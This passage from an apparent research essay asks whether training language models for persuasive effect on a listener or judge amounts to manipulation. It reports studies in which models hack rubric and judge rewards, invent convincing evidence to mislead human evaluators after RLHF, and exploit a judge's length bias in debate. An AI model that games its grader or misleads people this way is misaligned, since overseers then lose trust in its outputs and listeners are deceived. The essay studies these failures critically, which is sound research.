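In the Old Bailey experiment, the same model served as the juror and as the auditor that imposed the penalties and measured the results. A prosecutor could therefore improve its record either by inventing less or by inventing things that the auditor would miss. The researchers asked people to review the auditor's verdicts on 30 games, including some played by prosecutors trained with penalties, and the reviewers agreed with 95 percent of the verdicts. This is reassuring, though the sample is small and the reviewers could see the auditor's answers before giving their own.

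Any message-based objective that relies on a judge still rewards an effect on a listener, because the grade records the judge's reaction to the message. The system may therefore learn to persuade the judge that its arguments are sound instead of learning to make sound arguments.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem as a sum:

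grade = true quality + bias + noise

Suppose a judge is biased toward confident, detailed writing. A sound but plain draft with a true quality of 0.8 scores 0.8. A weaker draft with a true quality of 0.6 gains 0.3 from the bias and wins with 0.9. Training favors whatever raises the score, and a confident, detailed style may be easier to learn than better reasoning. Engineers call it *reward hacking* when a system raises its score without doing what its designers wanted.

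The original moral objection does not necessarily return in full, because nobody wrongs a grading program by exploiting its biases, and the system is no longer rewarded for what residents come to believe about the bridge. But if the judge has the same weaknesses as the residents, the practical danger remains, because training can produce messages that exploit those weaknesses even if no resident took part in it.

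Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a model to answer questions about a story and argue for its answers, using a reward model as a proxy for human approval. Human evaluators then had the story and three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. They approved more answers after the training, although the answers were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent with one reward model and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent with another. The trained model had become better at inventing convincing evidence, quoting selectively and keeping a bad argument consistent. Models rewarded for correct answers misled people far less often when they were wrong.

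In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious flaws in this experiment. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward only answers that sounded right. The model being trained saw only a short extract, which was not enough to work out the answer to about 86 to 88 percent of the questions. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and made some other changes, including using a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent and the reward hacking disappeared. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They still think that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they do not think this experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

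Newer experiments found the problem even when judges had detailed grading criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues used such a judge to train models to answer medical and scientific questions, then had three stronger models check each criterion that the judge had newly marked as met. With a weak judge, the share of these that all three checkers rejected rose during training from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With a strong judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent and showed no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting half of a two-part requirement or giving credit for a point that the answer had only implied.

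Even a strong judge could not make up for missing criteria. Judges who used the list of criteria preferred the trained model, but judges who rated the answers as a whole preferred the model from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to reward truth and relevance. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests an easy countermeasure, leaving out a random part of the list at each training step so that the model cannot tailor its answers to a fixed set of criteria. This raised a stronger judge's grades by up to 3 percent on one benchmark and 7 percent on another.

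### Checkers, evidence and opponents

A program that compares a final answer with the correct one, or checks each line of a proof, gives the same result however confident the writing is. It could confirm that message C gives the ratio in the inspector's report and that 40 out of 50 is 80 percent, but it could not determine whether a story about another bridge is relevant. Formal checks can also be incomplete. In a programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded code for passing two simple tests, and the trained model wrote incorrect programs that also passed the tests evaluators devised.

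When the set of evidence is fixed, a judge can also check ordinary arguments by comparing each claim with the list. This let Wei and colleagues count fabrications. But their penalties reduced coercion more than distortion, so checking claims against the list did not eliminate falsehoods. A speaker can also leave evidence out. A prosecutor who accurately quoted seven damaging items and omitted the alibi would have used none of the 11 forbidden strategies.

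An opponent has a reason to mention the alibi. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed training AI systems by having two of them debate before a judge, in the hope that each would expose the other's errors. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested a version of this on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). One model both wrote solutions and criticized them. A weaker model voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The writer's reward was the share of votes that it was right, and the critic's was the share that it was wrong.

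Without a critic, the writer soon learned to win over the judge with wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6 and stayed close to its peak. Training with an answer checker reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training with the checker. The stability may matter more than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

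The critic could manipulate the judge too. In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct, because the judge was biased toward long answers. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but this also prevented the critic from making a complicated point properly. They think debate training without a limit of this kind will usually teach the critic to exploit the judge. They also note that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) made solutions more accurate but taught the critic to win with spurious objections.

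*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that short debates did not help judges answer questions about a text without full access to the information. But debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. A dishonest debater can win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, and a panel of different judges may reduce that risk.

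Debate therefore limits selection for effect but doesn't end it, because both debaters still try to move the judge, as opposing lawyers do. The experiment by Kenton and colleagues also provides better evidence about the truth of answers than about the soundness of arguments. Its judge had to decide only whether the final answer was correct, so a solution that reached the right number by bad reasoning deserved to win under that standard.

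### Developers' rules for their own models

The norms that AI companies publish mostly restrict the methods a model may use to influence people. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, allows them to influence beliefs only by legitimate methods such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. It allows appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, and rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, whether through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis.

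In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation to test models. In their account, rational persuasion has transparent goals and leaves people room to deliberate. They hold that the process of manipulation always does some harm, even if the manipulation fails or turns out well for the person. The European Union's AI Act is narrower, prohibiting manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

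The companies' rules would exclude some messages that Wei and colleagues permitted. Time pressure and unconscious cues are hard to reconcile with leaving people room to deliberate. Message D breaks Anthropic's rule because it arouses more fear than the evidence warrants, although a description of a real danger might not break it. OpenAI's rule covers the prosecutor who leaves out the alibi only if the agenda is the model's own.

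Restricting the techniques a model uses to persuade people does not reliably control its effects on them. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and found that how often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behavior. This is no reason to relax the rules if manipulation is wrong regardless of its effects, but a developer who also worries about harmful outcomes has to measure them separately.

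All of these norms would permit message C, and they concern how a model behaves in conversation rather than how its developer trained it. DeepMind's requirement of transparent goals comes closest to covering selection for effect, but a developer could satisfy it by telling residents that the system is trying to help them understand the bridge, without mentioning the thirty-nine drafts it rejected.

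## Whether imitating human speakers avoids the problem

A system trained to satisfy a judge can learn to persuade the judge, so removing the listener from training still leaves some selection for persuasive effect. Imitation training removes the judge too, since the model learns only to write as people have written. An objector could therefore hold that the objection spares only systems trained by imitation.

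### The imitation objective

Imitation training minimizes a quantity called the loss. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, write out the usual formula, which for a single example is:

loss = −[ln P(y₁ | x) + ln P(y₂ | x, y₁) + ln P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

Here x is whatever came before the message, such as a question about a bridge. The y's are the tokens the speaker wrote, and P is the probability the model gave to each one, given everything before it. Since the logarithm of 1 is 0 and the logarithms of smaller numbers are negative, the loss is low when the model gave high probability to the speaker's words. Training lowers the average loss over all the examples.

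Suppose we ask 100 speakers about the bridge. Fifty send the plain report (A), ten the false ratio (B), ten the explanation (C) and thirty the frightening anecdote (D). If we treat each message as a single unit, a model that matches these proportions has an average loss of 1.17. D changes beliefs the most, but a model that sent it 80 times in 100, and the other messages proportionately less often, would have a loss of 1.75, so training would push the share of D back toward 30 in 100. If listeners stopped believing such anecdotes, the same text would still train the model to send D at that rate.

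The strongest case for imitation is that its objective does not rank messages by what happens in the listener's mind, so the objector's first premise is false of it. The listener's earlier words may appear in x, which lets the model answer a question, but the objective does not include what the listener later believes. In Sober's terms, training selects for resemblance to human text, and any effect on listeners is incidental.

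The formula has no term for truth or soundness either. In the example, the imitator sends B or D 40 times in 100. Klenk would call a person manipulative if they tried to influence someone while being this indifferent to revealing reasons. An imitator may not count as manipulative, because it isn't trying to influence anyone, but that does little to help a listener who receives the false ratio.

### Selection already present in human text

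Human authors revise for effect, so a model that copies their final drafts copies the results of that selection. Readers also select, by quoting and forwarding what moved them. Dalmiere and colleagues describe a project that searched 180 million promotional tweets and found 1.57 million pairs by the same author, posted close together and similar in meaning, that received very different numbers of likes. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of research made public up to October 2025, reports a study of election advertisements in which the ads a language model classed as highly persuasive had attracted much more spending and many more views.

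Suppose that people write A and D equally often, but readers repost D three times as often. D then makes up 75 percent of the reposts, and a model trained on them produces the frightening story three times in four. Developers usually delete exact duplicates before training, which weakens this effect, but they cannot easily delete all the stories that other writers based on a popular one.

Inherited selection matters most if manipulation depends on function, as in Klenk's account of generative AI. Biologists say that the function of a heart is to pump blood because pumping blood is why hearts persisted. Similarly, a story that spread because it scared people may still have the function of scaring them when a program repeats it. But the people who shaped human text had many different aims, and they pass on clear explanations as well as scare stories, whereas a belief-shift objective selects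 only for what moves people toward one conclusion.

Readers might also favor true claims, but only if they notice false ones. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. These were short conversations with strangers, whereas textbook readers have longer to find mistakes.

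### Choosing whom to imitate

A developer must also decide which speakers the model will copy. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, show how much this decision can matter. They hypothesize that a model trained on a huge body of text learns to simulate many *personas* (speakers with consistent values and style), and that later training assembles the assistant from fragments of them. To supply a single persona instead, they had another language model write short first-person reflections based on a list of values and inserted these into about a tenth of the training documents. They then minimized the ordinary imitation loss.

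In a test with moral dilemmas, the models that saw the reflections from the beginning gave truthfulness and justice the highest priority, while models that saw them only near the end, or not at all, favored learning and creativity. So a developer can choose a model's values while keeping the imitation objective, although the speaker imitated here was not human. The developer selects examples for the values they express rather than for their effect on a listener. Wei and colleagues likewise used method to select the clean games they showed their simulated prosecutors.

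In their 2025 experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues trained models to reproduce the most persuasive conversations from a set in which the persuader was always a language model. They first dropped conversations with six weaker models. For the rest, they predicted each participant's final attitude from the initial attitude, the issue, and traits such as age and politics. They then kept the quarter of conversations in which participants had ended up furthest above the prediction.

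The loss formula still has no term for listeners' reactions, but those reactions determined which examples the model was trained on. If a developer let the new model hold more conversations, trained it on the most effective quarter, and kept repeating this, the result would be the training loop for optimized persuasion, with imitation as the only training method.

### Imitating a persuader

Even unfiltered human text includes writing by salespeople, campaigners and swindlers, and an instruction can get a model to write like one of them. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models one of eight instructions at random. Some described techniques that human persuaders use, such as telling personal stories or *deep canvassing*, in which the persuader draws out and acknowledges the other person's views before arguing. The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, moved attitudes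 by 10.60 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.34 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction.

A human persuader who meets resistance tries another argument, and a model that imitates such a person well will do the same. Predicting what a persuader will say next may require working out what would persuade. So although the loss formula shows that nobody trained the model on the effects of its words, the trained model may still take those effects into account when it picks them.

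Imitation can also make a model persuade people when nobody has asked it to. In *Emergent Persuasion* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a small model on harmless examples of persuasion, and its score for attempting persuasion on conspiracy topics rose from 23 to 59 percent.

In 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested how persuasive an instruction can make a modern assistant. In one experiment, commercial models told to persuade with information competed against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The models moved attitudes by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters then practiced against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place, but they still lost by 4.1 points. The advantage disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write messages about as short as the debaters' and wait about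 as long before sending them.

The AI ordinarily wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about a minute and a half. A model can therefore learn human arguments from text without learning the limits on how fast a person can deliver them. Among participants contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4.

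Developers usually train assistants like these on human approval or success at tasks as well as on imitation, so we cannot tell from the experiments how persuasive a model would be if it had only copied people.

### Copying compared with scoring

The 2025 experiments come closer to a direct comparison. They involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political positions. In one experiment, the researchers tested a small and a large open-source model in four versions: unchanged, trained to copy the persuasive conversations, with replies chosen by a reward model that predicted how persuasive they would be, and with both the training and the reward model. They used a language model to check 466,769 claims from the three experiments, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

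| Comparison | Change in persuasive effect, in points | Change in share of accurate claims, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Copying persuasive conversations | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Instruction to use information | +2.29 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |

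The first two rows seem to favor imitation, since copying made the models more accurate and choosing by predicted effect made them less accurate. But part of the gain may be due to whom they copied. The researchers had left out several small models, and among the models they trained in the same way, larger ones were more accurate. The last row compares two versions of one commercial model that differ mainly in their later training, and outsiders do not know what OpenAI changed.

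Falsehood does not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more, and methods that made models produce more claims also tended to make those claims less accurate.

Dalmiere and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern for training. They had 835 Americans read texts on ten issues. Their small model refused to write persuasively until they trained it on conspiracy websites. Training it to imitate a collection of persuasive arguments then increased the attitude change it produced by 73 percent. Further training on pairs of arguments, one of which had persuaded readers more than the other, added almost nothing.

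The two results may be compatible. The models in the 2025 experiments were already instructed to persuade, and the conversations they copied came from other models with the same instructions, so there may have been little left to learn. A model just trained on conspiracy websites had more to learn from good examples. The 2026 study is also weaker evidence, because Dalmiere and colleagues did not register their plan in advance and built the pairs from the same arguments that the model had already copied. They note that failing to find a benefit does not show that there is none.

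### How hard a method selects

The *KL divergence* puts filtering and explicit optimization on the same scale. It measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the original model sends message m with probability p(m) and the new one sends it with probability q(m), then:

KL = sum over all messages of q(m) × ln[q(m) / p(m)]

The divergence is measured in nats and is zero if nothing has changed. Suppose a developer ranks human messages by their effect and trains a model to copy only the top tenth. Each of those messages becomes ten times as likely, so the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

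When a system sends the best of n drafts, a message that outscores a fraction u of all possible messages becomes n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely to be sent. The logarithm of this factor, averaged over the messages sent, is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.84 nats for 16 drafts. Tied scores can only reduce this figure.

| Method | Greatest divergence, in nats | Average effect, in standard deviations above the original |
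|---|---|---|
| Copying everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Copying the most effective quarter | 1.39 | 1.27 |
| Best of 12 drafts | 1.57 | 1.63 |
| Best of 16 drafts | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| Copying the most effective tenth | 2.30 | 1.75 |

The last column assumes that effects follow a bell curve and that the developer measures them perfectly. Copying the top tenth moves a model further from ordinary speech than openly choosing the best of 16 drafts, and increases the effect by about as much. We can therefore infer little about how strongly a system selects from the word "imitation".

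A human tournament suggests how much such a filter might increase persuasion. Before the 2026 experiments, 1,154 ordinary people competed to persuade others, and the researchers invited roughly the best tenth to the main study. The invited group moved attitudes by 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for people picked without a contest. The invited group also had more practice and better pay, which may explain part of the difference.

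The figures for copying and best-of-n can't be compared directly for the 2025 methods, because one applies to a whole conversation and the other to each reply. For copying, Hackenburg and colleagues filtered whole conversations, which allows at most 1.39 nats per conversation. Their reward model chose among 12 drafts at every reply, which allows up to about 11 nats over seven replies. This difference may help explain why choosing replies worked better than copying. The filter was also noisy, because a participant's view may have shifted for reasons unrelated to what the model wrote.

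KL divergence measures how far a model has moved, but not in which direction. A developer who kept only the best-spelled tenth of messages would also move the model by up to 2.30 nats, without selecting for effect on listeners.

### Quantilizers and penalties

Some designs fall between imitation and optimization. In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposed a system that starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions people would take. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps the top fraction q, and picks from these at random in proportion to their original probabilities. When q is 0.1, a perfect imitator of the most effective tenth of actions would learn the same distribution.

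A quantilizer is attractive because it limits expected harm. It makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times what that distribution would cause. If one human speaker in 1,000 would falsely claim that a bridge had collapsed, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so in at most 1 in 100 messages on average. A system that always picked the most effective message might make that claim every time.

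But the guarantee offers little protection against bad habits common among people. Thirty of the hundred speakers told the frightening story, and it has the largest effect on belief, so the top tenth consists entirely of that story and the quantilizer always tells it. If the goal is accurate belief, B and C tie for first, and half of the quantilizer's messages contain the false ratio. The guarantee also weakens over a conversation if the system selects again at every reply, because the factors multiply.

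A second intermediate design rewards effect but subtracts the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, which here is an imitator. The penalty is typically β times the KL divergence from that model. The model that maximizes this objective multiplies each human probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the reward for the four bridge messages is belief shift, the frightening story rises from 30 messages in 100 to 35 when β is 1 and to 80 when β is 0.1.

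### Whether the objection comes in degrees

These numbers make the complaint about selection more exact. With β at 1, about 5 listeners in 100 receive a different message than an imitator would have sent, and with β at 0.1, about 50 do. One could say that the system treats only those listeners as things to be moved, and that a weaker penalty wrongs more listeners without wronging each one more seriously.

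An objector who thinks any selection for effect is illegitimate can accept this count and still condemn both systems, just as we wouldn't excuse a doctor for deceiving only one patient in twenty. But this view would count against imitation too, because authors and readers had already selected the imitated text for effect. It would also condemn most human speech, which draws on the same stock of phrases and stories.

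The objector could avoid this result by objecting only to selection that the developer carries out. A developer who trains a model on unfiltered human text has not used listeners' reactions to decide what the model will say, even if the authors used those reactions to decide what to write. This rule is clear, but it still excludes filtered imitation, along with quantilizers and penalized training. It also depends on who did the selecting rather than on how much selection took place, so it would allow a model that copied an archive of successful propaganda if the developer chose the archive only because it was large and free.

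Strawson's account allows more for differences of degree, because he warned against a *wholly* objective attitude. On that view, a little selection among mostly human messages might resemble a speaker who cares how listeners will respond to an argument. It is harder to say how much selection would be too much. KL divergence cannot be used to decide this, because a shift toward explanations can have the same KL divergence as a shift toward scare stories.

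### What imitation costs

A pure imitator explains things about as well as the people it copies. In the bridge example, only ten speakers in a hundred give the explanation that would help a listener who underreacts to evidence, so an imitator would give it one time in ten. A system rewarded for the listener's understanding could learn to give it every time.

Early experience with assistants suggests that the loss can be large. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained on demonstrations and then on human approval, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text. Some of that gain came from copying better examples, and people don't always prefer the answer that teaches them more.

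A developer could improve an imitating tutor by having it copy only good teachers, but would first have to identify them. Choosing teachers by their students' results would be filtering by effect. Asking experts to judge the lessons avoids that, but the experts may rate the plain report as highly as the explanation.

A tutor trained to imitate human teachers can still respond to a student who says she is lost, because the teachers it copied did so, but it cannot learn from its own students. If its explanation of fractions confuses every class, it will give the next class the same explanation unless someone looks at the results and changes the training. A human teacher who refused to learn from results would seem negligent, and a student who enrolled to understand fractions would have good reason to prefer a tutor whose explanations someone had tested.

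## Whether a measured epistemic target rewards giving reasons

A tutor that learns from its own students has to test them, and training can reward only what the test records. According to the constitutive argument, understanding something requires grasping reasons. But a student who doesn't grasp the reasons may be able to earn the same score as one who does. Whether a measured target rewards giving reasons therefore depends on what else would raise the score. When the target is accurate belief, we can work this out exactly.

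### Accuracy with a rational listener

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a sender who chooses an investigation (which tests to run, which witnesses to call) and a listener who sees the outcome and updates by Bayes' rule. The listener's possible beliefs after any investigation average out to her starting belief. Suppose a resident starts with a 0.50 probability that the bridge needs repair. She moves to 0.80 if the inspector finds the crack and to 0.20 if he does not. The two results are equally likely, so the average is still 0.50. Conversely, for any spread of beliefs that has the listener's starting belief as its average, there is an investigation that would produce it. So the sender can choose only how the listener's beliefs spread around that average.

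Suppose the sender's reward is the listener's accuracy, measured by squared error, which forecasters call the Brier score. A belief of p has an error of (1 − p)² if the claim is true and p² if it is false. When the listener follows Bayes' rule, the claim is true with probability p, and the expected error is:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The expected error, p(1 − p), is 0.25 at a belief of 0.50, 0.16 at 0.80 or 0.20, and zero at certainty. The inspection therefore lowers it from 0.25 to 0.16, and a second, equally informative independent test would lower it to about 0.12. Because p(1 − p) is highest in the middle, spreading beliefs outward always lowers the expected error. Economists would say that the sender's payoff is *convex* in the listener's belief. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that full disclosure is best for every sender with a convex payoff, and no disclosure is best for every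 sender with a concave one.

"Bayesian Persuasion" uses the example of a prosecutor who is rewarded for convictions, not for the accuracy of the judge's beliefs. The judge knows that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and she convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A complete investigation would lead her to convict 30 percent. The prosecutor instead chooses an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60 percent, even though she knows how he designed it. If he were rewarded for her accuracy, he would investigate fully, because the partial investigation leaves an expected squared error of 0.15 in her estimate of guilt and a complete one leaves none. Cheng and You use the same theory to explain why persuaders often do better with partial transparency than with full disclosure.

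The theorem assumes that the sender cannot distort or conceal a result once he has it. A language model can do both, so the argument needs another step. If the justified belief is 0.80 and the listener ends at p, the expected error is 0.16 + (p − 0.80)². For a listener who follows Bayes' rule and takes reports at face value, the false report of 16 to 1 raises the error from 0.160 to 0.180, so the honest report scores better.

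Even in this ideal case, the reward favors true conclusions rather than reasons. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender loses nothing by replacing any signal with a recommended action that the listener then follows. Similarly, a resident who trusts the system ends at 0.80 whether she reads the full explanation or only the inspector's verdict (message E). In this literature, "full disclosure" means that the listener learns the truth, which someone can simply tell her.

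### Accuracy with a listener who misjudges evidence

The listener in the bridge example underreacts. She turns a reported ratio L into odds of L^β, with β equal to 0.5. To bring her to the correct odds of 4 to 1, a system that only reports a ratio must choose L so that L^β = 4. That gives L = 4^(1/β), or 16 to 1. The same formula for expected error gives these figures for the four messages:

| Message | Belief afterwards | Expected squared error |
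|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| A: plain report | 0.67 | 0.178 |
| B: false 16 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.160 |
| C: explanation | 0.80 | 0.160 |
| D: frightening anecdote | 0.95 | 0.183 |

Any other measure of accuracy would also score B and C equally, because it would depend only on where the listener's belief ends up. The one-line falsehood then scores better than the explanation if the developer penalizes length even slightly, or if the explanation sometimes fails. For example, if one listener in ten cannot follow C and stays at 0.67, C's average error rises to 0.162.

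How much the target rewards exaggeration depends on the listener's weakness. Cheng and colleagues also describe a "conservative" listener, who stops partway between her starting belief and the one Bayes' rule gives. If she stops halfway, no ratio can bring her above 0.75, so the falsehood that leaves her with the most accurate belief is a claim of complete certainty.

| Listener | Belief after an honest 4 to 1 | Reported ratio with the lowest error |
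|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 0.80 | 4 to 1 |
| Underreacts slightly (β = 0.8) | 0.75 | 5.7 to 1 |
| Underreacts (β = 0.5) | 0.67 | 16 to 1 |
| Underreacts severely (β = 0.25) | 0.59 | 256 to 1 |
| Overreacts (β = 1.5) | 0.89 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Conservative, stops halfway | 0.65 | certainty |

The tie between B and C hides one advantage of explanation. A good explanation helps anyone who follows it, while a false ratio has to match the listener's exponent. Suppose half the residents follow Bayes' rule, half have a β of 0.5, and the system must send everyone the same message. The best single ratio is then about 7 to 1, which gives an average error of 0.166, compared with 0.160 for an explanation that everyone follows. So the target favors explanation when the system addresses a crowd or does not know who is reading. A system that can adapt each message to its reader loses this incentive,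 and language models are good at adapting to individuals.

The choice of simulated listener matters for the same reason. Cheng and colleagues found that large language models playing the listener come fairly close to Bayes' rule by default, while smaller ones are noisier. A developer who trained against an unmodified large model would therefore tend to reward honest ratios, but would reward false ones if they added underreaction to make the simulated listener more human.

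### Whether listeners would learn to discount

People who use the same system for years might notice the exaggeration. Of the bridges it reports at 16 to 1, one in five turns out to be sound, whereas honest reports would make it about one in 17. A resident who spots this and corrects for it is back at 0.67. To get her to 0.80 again, the system would have to report 256 to 1, and after her next correction 65,536 to 1. No ratio would end this escalation, so in the long run the target would favor the explanation.

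This is a good argument about the long run, but it requires residents to learn how bridges turned out, remember what the system said, and recognize the pattern. People are not obviously good at this, as the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest. Training must also include the discounting, and a simulated listener who starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones cannot learn to distrust the system. A system trained on such listeners would get the full benefit of exaggeration without ever losing their trust.

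A resident may underreact because she has heard many speakers exaggerate and, with good reason, shrinks every figure she hears. An honest system would leave her below 0.80 until she learned to trust it, and a reward calculated after each conversation does not count the benefits of that trust years later. The accuracy reward would instead favor exaggeration, which would confirm that she was right to shrink the figures.

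Economists have begun to study persuasion of listeners who do not follow Bayes' rule. Cheng and colleagues summarize work by de Clippel and Zhang, who found that systematic mistakes in reasoning can change a sender's best strategy. For a broad class of mistakes, they also found that no two ways of updating rank in the same order across all persuasion problems, so we cannot say in general whether underreaction protects people or exposes them. But the sender in these problems cannot falsify a result, so the work bears on which tests an inspector would choose to run rather than on message B.

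### Leaving out true facts

A system rewarded for accuracy can also have an incentive to withhold a true fact. Suppose the bridge passed a visual inspection last spring, but visual inspections cannot detect cracks of this kind. A listener who followed Bayes' rule would ignore the result, so mentioning it would be harmless. A less careful resident finds it reassuring and halves her odds. If she had already read message C, her probability would fall from 0.80 back to 0.67, and her expected error would rise from 0.160 to 0.178. The system therefore gets a higher reward if it doesn't mention the inspection.

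Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this practice *rational manipulation*. In his example, Anna and Bob are discussing the ethics of abortion. Anna knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would take as evidence against her view. She thinks they would mislead him, so she doesn't mention them. Everything she does say is sincere, accurate and relevant. This counts as rational manipulation provided that Bob has no compelling reason to expect the omission, and Breakey argues that it wrongs Bob in three ways.

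The first concerns consent. People who try to persuade us usually present their account as thorough, which makes them more convincing. Bob presumably wants to decide on all the evidence he would consider relevant, so Anna's strategy works only if he does not know about it. The second concerns his *epistemic autonomy*, his standing as someone who can weigh evidence. Anna decides that he would weigh it badly and substitutes her own judgment without telling him, which denies him the chance to make the mistake and learn from it. The third concerns his *personal autonomy*. What he does because of the belief is less fully his own choice, and he has lost some control over how he learns.

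A defender of accuracy targets may answer that true beliefs matter more than the process of reaching them. The philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij argues similarly that interfering with people's inquiry does not infringe their autonomy when they want true beliefs only as a means to something else. Breakey replies that this depends on what the person wants. Jurors may care most about reaching the right verdict, and accept rules that keep misleading evidence from them. But most people also value making up their own minds. By this standard, an accuracy target is better suited to a driver who only wants to know whether to cross the bridge than to a resident deciding how to vote on the repairs.

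Breakey allows many omissions. A speaker who is short of time may concentrate on the strongest points, an author cannot answer every reader's particular worry, and nobody expects a scientist to bring up conspiracy theories. Leaving out a distraction only to keep the discussion good is not manipulation either, because the speaker is not trying to win. This last exception does not cover a system that drops the visual inspection because mentioning it lowers the score. A system that announced that it leaves out misleading facts would have a better defense, since Breakey does not count an omission as rational manipulation if the listener has been warned.

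He also points out that a belief that depends on an omission may collapse when the missing fact turns up, which a developer could test for. Suppose the developer measures the resident's belief only after a neighbor has mentioned the visual inspection. Her belief drops to 0.67 if the system left the inspection out, but stays at 0.80 if the system brought it up and explained why it does not matter. Measuring later, and after exposure to opposing evidence, would therefore reward a fuller account. However, the developer would have to guess which facts people will come across, and the system could still omit the rest without penalty.

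### Readers who make forecasts

Band and colleagues trained a model on an accuracy target of this kind. The model wrote a paragraph on a topic, and a reader used it to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer. Like squared error, this score is best on average when the reader's probabilities match the true ones. Readers of the resulting model, based on Llama 2 7B, were much better calibrated than readers of a comparison model rewarded for factual correctness, and about as accurate. The improvement carried over to scientific questions and short biographies, which were not in the training.

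Two details limit what this shows about reasons. The reader during training was a pair of small language models, one to pick out the possible answers in the paragraph and one to estimate their probabilities. Band and colleagues thought this would work because reading off a list of answers with percentages is easy. Such a reader takes stated percentages more or less at face value, so honest percentages score best, as they do with the rational resident. A reader that shrank every stated percentage would have rewarded overconfidence. People took part only in the final evaluation. The researchers wanted to study users who rely heavily on the model, so they told participants to ignore what they already knew about the answers. That instruction also removed the most obvious way for participants to resist a mistaken paragraph.

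The other detail is what the model learned to write. A sample biography of a racing-car designer gives 75 percent confidence that he was chief designer for teams such as Ferrari and McLaren, and 90 percent that he won several design awards, without explaining either figure. Like message E, the inspector's verdict, these statements give readers a level of confidence but no reasons for it. For someone who needs a quick and honest estimate, that is better than confident error. But it also shows that a model can meet an accuracy target without giving readers any reasons to assess.

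### Tutors rewarded for a student's answer

Teaching offers a harder test, because the aim is for students to do something for themselves. In Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, the tutor was a model with 7 billion parameters, and the student was another language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They discussed a mathematics problem that the student usually got wrong. The student then attempted the same problem several times with the whole conversation still in view. The reward was:

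reward = share of correct attempts − λ × (1 if any judge objected, otherwise 0)

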